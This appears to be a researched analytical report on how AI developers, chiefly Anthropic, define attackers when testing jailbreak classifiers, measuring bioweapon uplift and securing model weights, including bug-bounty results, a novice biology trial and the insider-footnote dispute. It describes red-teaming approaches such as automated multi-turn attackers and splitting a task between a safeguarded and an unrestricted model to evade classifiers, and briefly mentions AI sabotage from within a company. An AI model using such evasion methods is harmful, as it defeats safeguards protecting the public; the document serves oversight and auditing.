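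In May 2025, Anthropic concluded that its safeguards met a standard that depended on the meaning of "persistent", and released Claude Opus 4 under the new protections. Its proxy attackers included participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws, run with HackerOne. Anthropic invited experienced red-teamers and people with a record of finding jailbreaks. Before the launch, they attacked the new classifiers on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found ways to fix them.

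Those testers were presumably much better at jailbreaking than the people Anthropic was worried about, who had basic technical backgrounds. This counts in the safeguards' favour. But Anthropic says only that finding a universal jailbreak takes "significant effort from experts", without giving hours, and leaves the fuller argument to a separate report. (The title of a research paper it cites mentions thousands of hours of red-teaming.) It didn't put a number on "persistent" either, so an outsider can't tell from this account whether finding a jailbreak takes more effort than a persistent attacker would make.

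### One set of safeguards, many attackers

A year later, Anthropic gave far more detail in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two versions of one model. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 is for the public, and its classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and a few other subjects. In most of Anthropic's products, when a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

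Anthropic says it expects the cyber classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is closer to a usable description of an attacker than anything the frameworks say about jailbreaking, because it gives a skill level and a rough duration. Anthropic then reports how a range of attackers performed.

| Proxy attacker | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A standard hacking benchmark, with no attempt to hide | 410 runs | Classifiers flagged 407 |
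| An unnamed partner using 30 public jailbreaks | Not stated | No harmful single requests answered |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one task | No success |
| ALICE | Not stated | Uneven blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| An automated attacker built on Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
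| Trajectory Labs | 5 days adapting an earlier attack, and about 5 more seeking a universal jailbreak | One demanding task and several simpler ones completed, but no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers, then some steps of longer tasks |

The outside companies and the public bounty hunters mostly attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards very similar to the final ones for Fable 5. The unnamed partner and the UK institute both tested those final safeguards with single harmful requests about hacking, so their results are the cleanest comparison in the table. The partner used jailbreaks that were already public and got no answers. The institute's red-teamers developed their own and were getting answers within hours. A tester who assumes the attacker copies jailbreaks from a forum would call the safeguards excellent, while one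 who assumes a skilled professional would not. Each would be right about their own attacker, but the first would no longer be right if a professional posted a working jailbreak on the forum.

Hours of effort also aren't comparable between attackers. The public bounty hunters spent about 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and their two successes came at a rate of one in 50,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with that success rate would need about 35,000 of them for an even chance of success. The UK institute's team got its first results within a few hours. Part of the difference is that the bounty hunters had to complete whole tasks, while the institute's early success consisted of single answers. The bounty hunters also had more limited access. They couldn't connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't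 go back a step in the conversation after a refusal. Anthropic lists both restrictions as reasons for caution.

The UK institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from its times. Its testing window was short, the results were interim, and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It says the effort does not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compare with other models'.

Whether the safeguards met Anthropic's own expectation depends on what "hold up" means. They lasted a few hours if a single harmful answer counts as a failure. If only the reliable completion of long attacks counts, they were still holding after two or three days, and the institute was still testing them at the time of release. Anthropic has a reason to prefer the second standard, because large-scale abuse would depend on long automated tasks. It could have settled the question by stating what the experts must fail to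 do.

The automated attacker gives the most useful comparison between models because it is the same each time. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.7 could usually do, so the drop comes from the safeguards rather than a lack of ability, and is good evidence of a large improvement. But judging 5% a pass or a fail requires a threshold, and the definition of that threshold would have to include how closely a real attacker resembles this program.

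### A trial with 153 novices

All of those proxies represent the breaker, the person who gets past the safeguards. A test of whether a model crosses a capability threshold needs proxies for the harm-doer, and the testers have to turn "novice" into criteria for recruiting participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers advertised at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston. Applicants had to be adults who knew enough English to follow safety rules and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Participants were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone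 on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, so the trial measured uplift, not the strength of any safeguard.

Whether these people were novices depends on the framework. Half came from biological fields and so fit OpenAI's definition. About a third came from other sciences, engineering or mathematics and are borderline. A tester who followed OpenAI's wording strictly might have excluded the remaining 18%, who came from the humanities and elsewhere.

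The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Of the 77 participants with AI models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), and of the 76 without, 5 did (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result doesn't show that the models made no difference. They could have cut a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half, and the data fit both possibilities about equally well.

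The trial found "no significant difference", but it would probably have found the same if the model had doubled a novice's odds of success, because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they actually saw, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, just short of the usual standard of significance. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the AI group than of the other group. After seeing how few people finished, the team also devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimates that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is some evidence against very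 large effects for these people, tasks and models.

The UK AI Security Institute found a larger effect than Hong and colleagues' trial did when it asked people without the relevant expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The large gap between this result and the trial's is not surprising, because writing a plan and carrying it out are different skills. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach hands-on laboratory skills better than text does. The institute also reports that novices who used a model more during laboratory experiments were more likely to succeed, while Hong and colleagues found no such pattern on the task where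 they checked. This conflict is hard to resolve because the institute reports little about how it ran its laboratory studies.

The trial leaves out many people whom a framework might call novices. Participants could not message a friend who knew some biology, pool their efforts, or study at home. Four in ten of those with AI models never uploaded a picture, so the trial may poorly represent novices who are good with AI. A real novice might also have a year instead of eight weeks. However, the researchers made the work easier by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real novice would have to find, and by simplifying some of the tasks. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues say that the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

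### Why Mythos 5 did not cross the line

In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The threshold concerns a "well-resourced team" that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic also wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

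Both statements are about well-resourced attackers, so they differ in what the model does for the attackers rather than in the attacker label. A model crosses this threshold if it can *substitute* for the missing specialist. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of making a novel weapon, but can't replace most forms of world-class expertise.

The words "most forms" also matter, because Anthropic says the model may already be able to substitute for world-class experts in a few areas. Whether that is enough depends on which skills the team already has. If a project needs six specialists, a model that can replace one of them may give a team with the other five everything it needs, but it gives little to a team with none. The threshold describes the team's resources but not its existing skills.

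The best evidence for crossing came from an exercise in defensive plant biology. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Expert graders thought that producing such plans without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days.

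Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. That may be right, but every team had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Even if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five, so the exercise is a warning sign but too small to be strong evidence.

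Against crossing, Anthropic gives two main reasons. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgement was poor. It would carry out plans containing flaws that it had itself noticed, for example. In another trial, five teams used it to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. (Anthropic calls these teams "non-expert", although each included a biologist with a PhD. A tester working from the everyday meaning of the word would have recruited very different people.)

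Anthropic also gives a broader reason, which rests on an assumption about the attacker. Getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with AI and often several rounds of revision, and Anthropic doubts that performance in its tests would carry over to ordinary use. That doubt is reasonable for most users but much less so for a team with millions of dollars, which could hire the same kind of AI expert that Anthropic gave to the biologists. Anthropic also expects that better prompting and software could fix some of the model's faults, such as invented citations and forgotten instructions. The model's weakness in coming up with new ideas is therefore a better reason for the verdict than the difficulty of using it well.

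The finding also falls into a gap between Anthropic's thresholds. The lower threshold covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who are making known kinds of weapon. The higher one covers strong teams and novel weapons but requires substitution, so significant help to a strong team making a novel weapon meets neither threshold. The June finding would have been much harder to place below Anthropic's March 2025 threshold, which concerned substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs".

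Although Fable 5 stayed below the threshold, Anthropic added new classifiers to restrict advanced biology research and said it would give vetted researchers access to the unrestricted abilities. It conceded that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could still have a significant chance of getting those abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic still rates the overall risk as low, partly because it doesn't believe such states are making this a priority. That rating therefore depends partly on what attackers want to do, which no test of the model or its safeguards can measure.

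Anthropic reached the same verdict on the successor model, Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, with what it called some uncertainty. Its wording for attackers keeps changing. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the uplift to "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons" was limited. That phrase defines attackers by what they can't do, so it covers both a curious teenager and a billion-dollar programme that has never managed to build a weapon.

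### What paid testers can't imitate

The proxy used in a safeguard test can be weaker or stronger than the attacker it stands for. If red-teamers give up, that is strong evidence for the safeguard when they are better than any plausible attacker, but it means little when they are weaker. It therefore helps to know how a proxy differs from the attacker, and most proxies are weaker in some ways and stronger in others.

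Paid testers stop when the work no longer pays. Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5 was so hard that nobody won anything, and the company moved participants to hourly pay, partly to keep them interested. An attacker who wants to cause harm may not need that incentive, but he has to worry that any blocked request might lead to a ban or a police investigation. He can also switch to an easier target. The UK institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. A sensible attacker would try the weaker systems first.

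Real attackers have more time than testers. A test before release lasts days or weeks, and the model then stays on the market for months. Anyone can attack it during that period, and only one person has to succeed and share the result. The developer can repair its filters in the meantime, which partly offsets this advantage, but the test covers only the safeguards as they were before release.

Attackers also differ in how well they know the subject. A professional jailbreaker can tell that a model has stopped refusing, but may not know whether its answer about biology is correct. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its measure of success, how often a model complies, doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Hong and colleagues suggest that their novices may have lacked the knowledge to spot wrong answers. A jailbreak that a red-team report counts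 as a complete success might therefore be of little use to a novice. It would be much more useful to a trained virologist, but few jailbreakers have that training. A more realistic proxy for an attacker would be a pair of people, one to break the safeguards and one to judge the model's answers.

Attackers can also use other AI models. The Fable 5 bounties allowed this as long as the model under attack did all the key intellectual work. That rule makes sense for measuring a safeguard, because otherwise a participant could win with work that the safeguard never had a chance to block. But a real attacker doesn't have to follow it, and can give the innocent-looking parts of a project to the most capable safeguarded model and the rest to a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

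Anthropic's automated attacker imitates a real attacker better in this respect, since it can try again after a refusal and break a task into smaller pieces. But it ran on Opus 4.7, which was already behind Anthropic's best model in June 2026. An attacker a year later could have a much stronger assistant and might finish well over 5% of the tasks, even if Anthropic had not changed the safeguards.

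## Did Anthropic meet its 2025 standard for protecting model weights?

In 2025 Anthropic had a published list of the types of attackers its security should stop from stealing model weights. The list was much more specific than a phrase such as "well-resourced", but informed readers still disagreed about whether Anthropic was meeting its own standard, largely because they interpreted "insider" differently.

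The list belonged to the ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). The standard applied, among others, to models that might significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To meet it, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were:

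- hacktivists
- criminal hacker groups
- organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- internal employees
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

Anthropic left state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company out of the standard. It also left out "a small number (~10)" of non-state actors with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attacks on software flaws unknown to the defender. It expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't make these groups much more dangerous.

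Anthropic could excuse at most ten thieves in this way. If a gang stole the weights and Anthropic called it one of the ten, a critic could question whether so few groups were as capable as that gang. But Anthropic didn't name any of the ten, so the critic would have to make their own list.

### The footnote of 14 May 2025

Anthropic rewrote its footnote on the words "internal employees" eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under the standard. In version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, Anthropic promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones.

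Anthropic defined these two kinds of insider by their access. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to "systems that process model weights", or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and can't request it. Skill isn't part of either definition, so an expert hacker in the finance department who lacks this access is a basic insider.

Suppose an engineer with gambling debts copies the weights to sell them. In March, he was probably among the insiders Anthropic had promised to guard against, since no state had recruited him. From 14 May, the promise no longer applied to him if his job gave him access to the relevant systems. An engineer without that access would have found the theft much harder, so the new wording excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights.

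Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote" in its version log. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic wrote that the weapons risk it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that the few employees capable of theft don't significantly affect the risk. The same security standard applied to models that could automate an entry-level researcher's job, but for those models Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

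The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. He pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, because Anthropic hadn't explained what it meant by "systems that process model weights". He thought the exclusion could cover a large share of the staff if these included every system that lets someone work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface.

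Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could exclude so many insiders and still protect the weights from organised criminals, who typically hack an insider and use that person's access. A gang that tricks an engineer into giving up her password is in scope, but the engineer whose account it uses is not. Security systems often can't distinguish the gang's activity from the engineer's, so measures that stop the gang would have to stop many thefts by the engineer too. Anthropic did have one control that works against both. According to its May 2025 report on the standard, an employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval.

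Greenblatt also rejected Anthropic's reason for the change. He argued that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread to people who want to build weapons. The standard also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, and he thought models just below that threshold would be very powerful.

Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had been out of compliance before it changed the footnote. The policy required the ASL-3 protections once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed them. He asked why Anthropic would change the March wording if its security already met it. He also offered some innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic had met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. The timing is some evidence for his suspicion, but companies also tend to tidy up a rule just before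 they have to apply it, and only Anthropic's internal assessment from early May could show which happened. Greenblatt didn't think the immediate danger was large, and he considered other companies' security commitments worse.

The day before, the journalist Garrison Lovely had reported on a different change in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025). In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely argued that it had not fully done so, and asked what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an outside trust. After reading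 Greenblatt's post, Lovely called the insider change "a more significant walkback" than the one he had reported.

The spokesperson's answer explains who may lower the standard, but not whether Anthropic met it on a given day. Lovely noted that Anthropic itself made that judgment.

### An espionage team inside a cloud company

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a more specific accusation in November 2025. Anthropic rents computers from other companies to run its models, so its weights are only as safe as those companies' data centres. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued in roughly these steps:

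1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and none of its exclusions covers such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. All three companies hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give its espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for instance by altering the access logs.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
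5. So Anthropic isn't highly protected against an attacker on its own list, and is in breach of its policy.

The second step is inferred from the many regions where the three companies offer Claude. This is good evidence that copies of the weights are in many places, but weaker evidence about how well each place is guarded.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, doubted the third step. He didn't think these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that executives would be likely to approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three had a team capable of the theft, and about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But the standard was about whether Anthropic was protected if such a team tried. If a theft would be easy but nobody is tempted, the weights may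 be safe in practice without Anthropic having met the standard.

For the fourth step, a technical claim, Habryka cited a paper in which Anthropic described the measures needed to protect a model from someone with physical control of the machine, and said that most of them weren't yet standard in data centres. Another participant replied that Amazon had designed its servers so that no employee, however privileged, can reach a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. Neither claimed to have examined a machine that runs Claude, and a favourable review of Amazon's design wouldn't cover Google's or Microsoft's.

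The first step depends on the exclusions. Habryka didn't think the cloud companies were among the ten or so powerful non-state actors, because the theft wouldn't need state backing or a novel attack on unknown flaws, and because it would be hard to keep the list to ten if Amazon and Google were on it. His first reason is the weaker one, since Anthropic defined the ten by their capabilities rather than by the attack they would use, and Google surely has the money and the skill. Anthropic might reasonably have argued that Google was one of the ten, but in the published exchange Karnofsky and his colleague Jason Clinton relied instead on the exclusion of insiders.

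### The replies from Anthropic

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, first answered that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it runs its models, including in cloud environments. He said it had made no exceptions, though he couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka took this to mean that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's help, and agreed that, if so, Anthropic was in compliance. He asked Clinton to confirm that interpretation.

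Clinton replied briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. He added some comments off the record. His first answer had suggested that Anthropic had protected the weights in the cloud, whereas this reply implied that at least some of the people Habryka was worried about were outside the standard. Both could be true, since a company can apply the same controls everywhere and still not aim to stop every person at every site.

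Karnofsky also said that the May update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. When Habryka objected that "insiders" plainly meant people who work for Anthropic, Karnofsky looked up "insider risk" and found a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported something closer to his own reading. He found it natural to group everyone with authorised access, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons, whoever employs them. A company also has its own reasons to keep the group small and vet its members.

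Habryka replied that he had talked to between 5 and 15 people about the question, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was "pretty confident" that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. Chatbots given the policy also agreed with Habryka. This is fairly weak evidence, because he chose the people, and a chatbot's answer can depend on how someone asks. He also argued that Karnofsky's reading had absurd consequences. Under that reading, Anthropic could give a rival company's chief executive unencrypted weights on a promise not to use them, and if the executive then stole them, the theft would count as the work of an insider.

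The two of them also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka and those he had asked expected it to cover 50 to 100 people. He estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 under what he took to be Anthropic's reading. He didn't show how he reached either figure. If both are roughly right, the group is at least 20 times as large under the wider reading.

The group's size matters because a theft by any member wouldn't count as a failure to meet the standard. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries is about 0.7% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500. Each member also has an account that an outside criminal might take over.

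Karnofsky didn't accept the larger figure. He said he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that the definition would cover fewer outsiders than people inside Anthropic. If he was right and 50 to 100 was a good estimate for Anthropic's own staff, the whole group would be smaller than 200.

But the two men were counting different people. The footnote refers to access to the *systems that process* the weights, whereas Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access to the *weights* themselves. A data-centre manager may be able to walk up to a machine, or log in to it, without having permission to read the weights it holds. Karnofsky also said that, even after asking around, he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote as it did.

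That concession revived Habryka's argument. If data-centre managers without permission to read the weights aren't sophisticated insiders, the May update doesn't exclude them, and Anthropic has to be protected against them. Karnofsky agreed that they were in scope and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that the verdict wasn't his to give and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security. Habryka thought such protection unlikely. The dispute had started over the meaning of a word, but it was now about whether these managers could get the weights out of the machines, and neither of them could see how to take the matter further.

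### Which readings lead to a breach?

The table shows whether Anthropic met its standard in the case of theft by a cloud company's own team, depending on who counts as an excluded insider and whether the team could succeed.

| Excluded insiders | The team could extract the weights | The team could not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff with access to the systems (Habryka's reading) | Breach | No breach |
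| Also partners' staff with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's reading) | Breach, unless the theft needs one of these people | No breach |
| Also partners' staff with access to the machines (the reading Habryka first attributed to Anthropic) | No breach | No breach |

The table assumes that the cloud companies aren't among the ten excluded actors. It also assumes that failing against one listed group breaches the standard, which isn't certain, since Anthropic promised protection against "most attackers". Someone defending Anthropic could argue that three companies are a tiny fraction of all possible attackers. But by that reasoning, Anthropic could fail against any one of the listed groups and still claim to have met the standard, which would make the list almost pointless.

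Habryka has the better reading of the 2025 text. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and it justified the May change by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. A separate clause covered partners and required Anthropic to document how models would meet the criteria even in a partner's environment. However, the footnote defines the two kinds of insider by what they can access and doesn't mention who employs them. A participant in the discussion also found one passage in RAND's report on securing model weights that gives company employees only as an example of insiders, though nearly every other passage mentions only employees.

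Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with his interpretation. A breach also requires the theft to be feasible, so the 75% is not his confidence that a breach occurred. Combining it with, for example, a 60% chance that a cloud company's team could extract the weights (an invented figure) would give a 45% probability of a breach, counting only his reading. His "probably" therefore depends a good deal on his view of data-centre hardware.

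Under the policy, where the wording was "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic would follow the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive, and would aim to clarify it in the next update. The company could therefore settle the meaning for its own purposes, and outsiders who read it differently had no one else to appeal to.

### What better wording could settle

Adding one sentence to the footnote could have settled most of the argument about what the policy meant. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for the major cloud companies, a different word for the excluded group, or at least a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push to clarify or revise the policy in its next version, but the episode also made him doubt that such detailed commitments were wise.

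Anthropic could also have written "authorised access to model weights" if it meant that. It could have stated whether the standard covers an attack in which a partner's executives cooperate. None of this would have revealed how its partners guard their machines.

Its earlier record shows how much easier a verdict is when the commitment is precise. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days later than the three-month interval allowed. It could find so small a lapse because both the deadline and the date of completion were numbers. (Even then, it described the definition of the interval as ambiguous and rewrote it.)

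Other parts of the dispute need inspection, however the standard is worded. An examiner would have to find out which sites hold the weights, whether the weights are encrypted while a model is running, and how many people at each company can reach the machines or approve access for others. Access records could replace Habryka's two estimates with a count. The examiner would also need a test in which skilled people try to extract the weights from a machine they physically possess. Anthropic probably couldn't arrange this alone, because the cloud company owns the machine. A realistic test would also need the cloud company's executives to cooperate, since the scenario assumes that they have told their own security staff to ignore the attack.

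### What Anthropic disclosed about its defences

The threat actor section of Anthropic's May 2025 report mostly repeats the policy's list but changes some labels. Anthropic renamed internal employees "basic insiders", in line with the new footnote. The excluded attackers include nation-state attackers and "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors", which are groups as capable as the skilled, patient intruders in Google's framework. Anthropic omitted the limit of about ten from this section but quoted the full standard, including that limit, in an appendix.

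The different wording makes it less clear who is excluded. Someone could argue that an excellent espionage team at a cloud company is an APT-level actor and therefore out of scope, even though the policy lists corporate espionage teams as in scope. Anthropic probably didn't intend a change, since the section presents its list as the policy's own, but an auditor would have to decide which wording to use.

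Anthropic also listed six routes of attack, but did not mention theft by whoever already runs the data centre, such as a cloud provider. One route was an attack on the supply chain, which included attacks on cloud providers. Its examples of physical attacks were breaking into offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, and coercing employees.

The report says that Anthropic's cloud partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, including role-based access, separation of systems, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insider threats. The last item suggests that Anthropic had considered malicious staff at its partners. But it doesn't settle who counts as an insider under the footnote, because a Google employee is an insider at Google whatever the footnote means.

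The best-known new control, which Anthropic called preliminary, limited how fast data could leave the secure systems. Because a model's weights are very large, a thief who can send out only a little at a time is more likely to be noticed. The limit should help against an outside hacker who has broken into the network, but probably much less against a team that can attach its own equipment to those systems.

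The policy asked for plans to have outsiders validate the threat modelling, audit a sample of the controls and run expert attacks. In the report, Anthropic said that outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions. It also listed four security certifications and promised further reviews and penetration tests. But it didn't name these auditors, publish their findings or say whether they had examined a partner's data centre. A design review can show that the planned controls make sense, but not that they work at every site. Anthropic said it wasn't claiming "total assurance".

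### What replaced the list

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, as version 3.0. It now publishes roadmaps with safety goals and risk reports covering all its deployed models, and it has since added provisions for outside review of those reports. The dispute about cloud companies doesn't appear in its changelog. When Anthropic announced the new version, it said that implementing the ASL-3 standard as a whole "did prove feasible", and described the deployment half as mainly about attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise". That fits Karnofsky's explanation that at this level of capability he was worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

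The current policy no longer lists the seven groups. For models at the lower weapons threshold, it refers to individual users, relatively small teams and opportunistic theft. Habryka's scenario now seems to fall outside that standard, because a theft planned by Amazon executives would be neither opportunistic nor the work of a small team. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends protection against "malicious employees and other insiders". The word "other" implies that some insiders aren't employees, which is closer to Karnofsky's usage, but it's still unclear whether they include a manager at a Google data centre.

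## What can auditors, reviewers and regulators check when the attacker is undefined?

The argument over Anthropic's weight security stalled partly because neither man could inspect the data centres. An auditor could have inspected them, but nothing she found there would have told her whether a cloud company's staff counted as insiders. Access and definitions solve different problems, and an audit needs them to different degrees depending on what it asks:

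- Did the developer follow its own procedure?
- Does the evidence show that the safeguard meets the stated bar?
- Is the stated bar high enough to prevent the harm?

Suppose a developer promises to test before each release whether its safeguards stop "moderately resourced" actors, and to have a committee review the results. An auditor with full access finds two red-team reports and the committee's minutes. One team spent $40,000 over three weeks and found no jailbreak. The other spent $400,000 over two months and found one that worked on most questions. The committee read both reports and approved the release.

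The auditor can confirm from the reports, dates and minutes that the developer followed its procedure. She can't tell whether the safeguards met the required standard, because "moderately resourced" is undefined. They probably did if it means a budget of up to $40,000, and they didn't if it means up to $500,000. More access won't help, because she already has every document.

An auditor can partly judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. If an intelligence agency tells her that the groups most likely to attack have about $30,000, she can say that the safeguards would probably stop them. But her judgment applies only to the current safeguards. Because the developer's promise doesn't define the attacker, the developer could weaken the safeguards next year until they stop only attackers with up to $10,000, and still claim to be keeping the same promise.

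It can be hard to check even whether a developer followed its own procedure if that procedure refers to an undefined attacker. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, required testers to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. An auditor could have confirmed that the tests took place, but not that the testers matched those efforts.

### When the auditor writes the definition

When a developer leaves the attacker undefined, an auditor can supply a definition. The source of that definition determines whether she is still checking the developer's claim.

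If an auditor takes her definition of the attacker from the internal threat model that the developer used when it made the claim, she is checking the developer's claim. If she proposes a definition and the developer accepts it before the test, she is checking a new and clearer claim, and the result doesn't settle what the developer's earlier statements meant. If she picks a definition alone, the public may learn a lot from the test, but the developer can dismiss a failure, and a critic can dismiss a pass, by saying that the developer's claim was about a different attacker.

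Some verdicts hold under any reasonable definition of the attacker, and Anthropic reached one about itself in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure disclosed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, but many "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors".

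CB-1 is Anthropic's short name for its lower weapons threshold, so a "CB-1 actor" is someone with a basic technical background. That label is imprecise, but the imprecision doesn't matter here, because Anthropic thinks a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. If the vendors had checked identity documents and phoned referees, the verdict would have been harder to reach, because somebody would have had to decide whether a CB-1 actor can forge a reference.

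Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. A model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff read the remaining 62.

The same episode shows that a definition can cover the wrong attribute. Anthropic describes these attackers by their education, not by how they reach the model. An auditor could have recruited biology graduates, watched the public product's classifiers defeat them, and truthfully reported that the safeguard worked against people with basic technical backgrounds. She would have missed the 50,000 people for whom it was switched off, as Anthropic did. Anthropic admitted in August that its previous risk report, from February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its assessment of the risk in February from very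 low to low.

### What Anthropic lets outsiders review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In one, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. This review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer does not have to assess whether a small team could jailbreak the model. The reviewer could check, for example, that a risk report appeared every three to six months, that at least 200 employees saw it without redactions, and that the changelog records each change to the policy.

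The other kind, external review of the risk reports, goes much further. The reviewer receives a report with only legally necessary redactions, then comments publicly on whether it contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong the reasoning is, and which main claims she disputes. Anthropic must discuss in each report whether it has crossed its thresholds and, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the matching safeguard standards. A reviewer could therefore publish, without breaking confidentiality rules, that nobody can assess Anthropic's claim about "relatively small teams" until Anthropic says how small they are.

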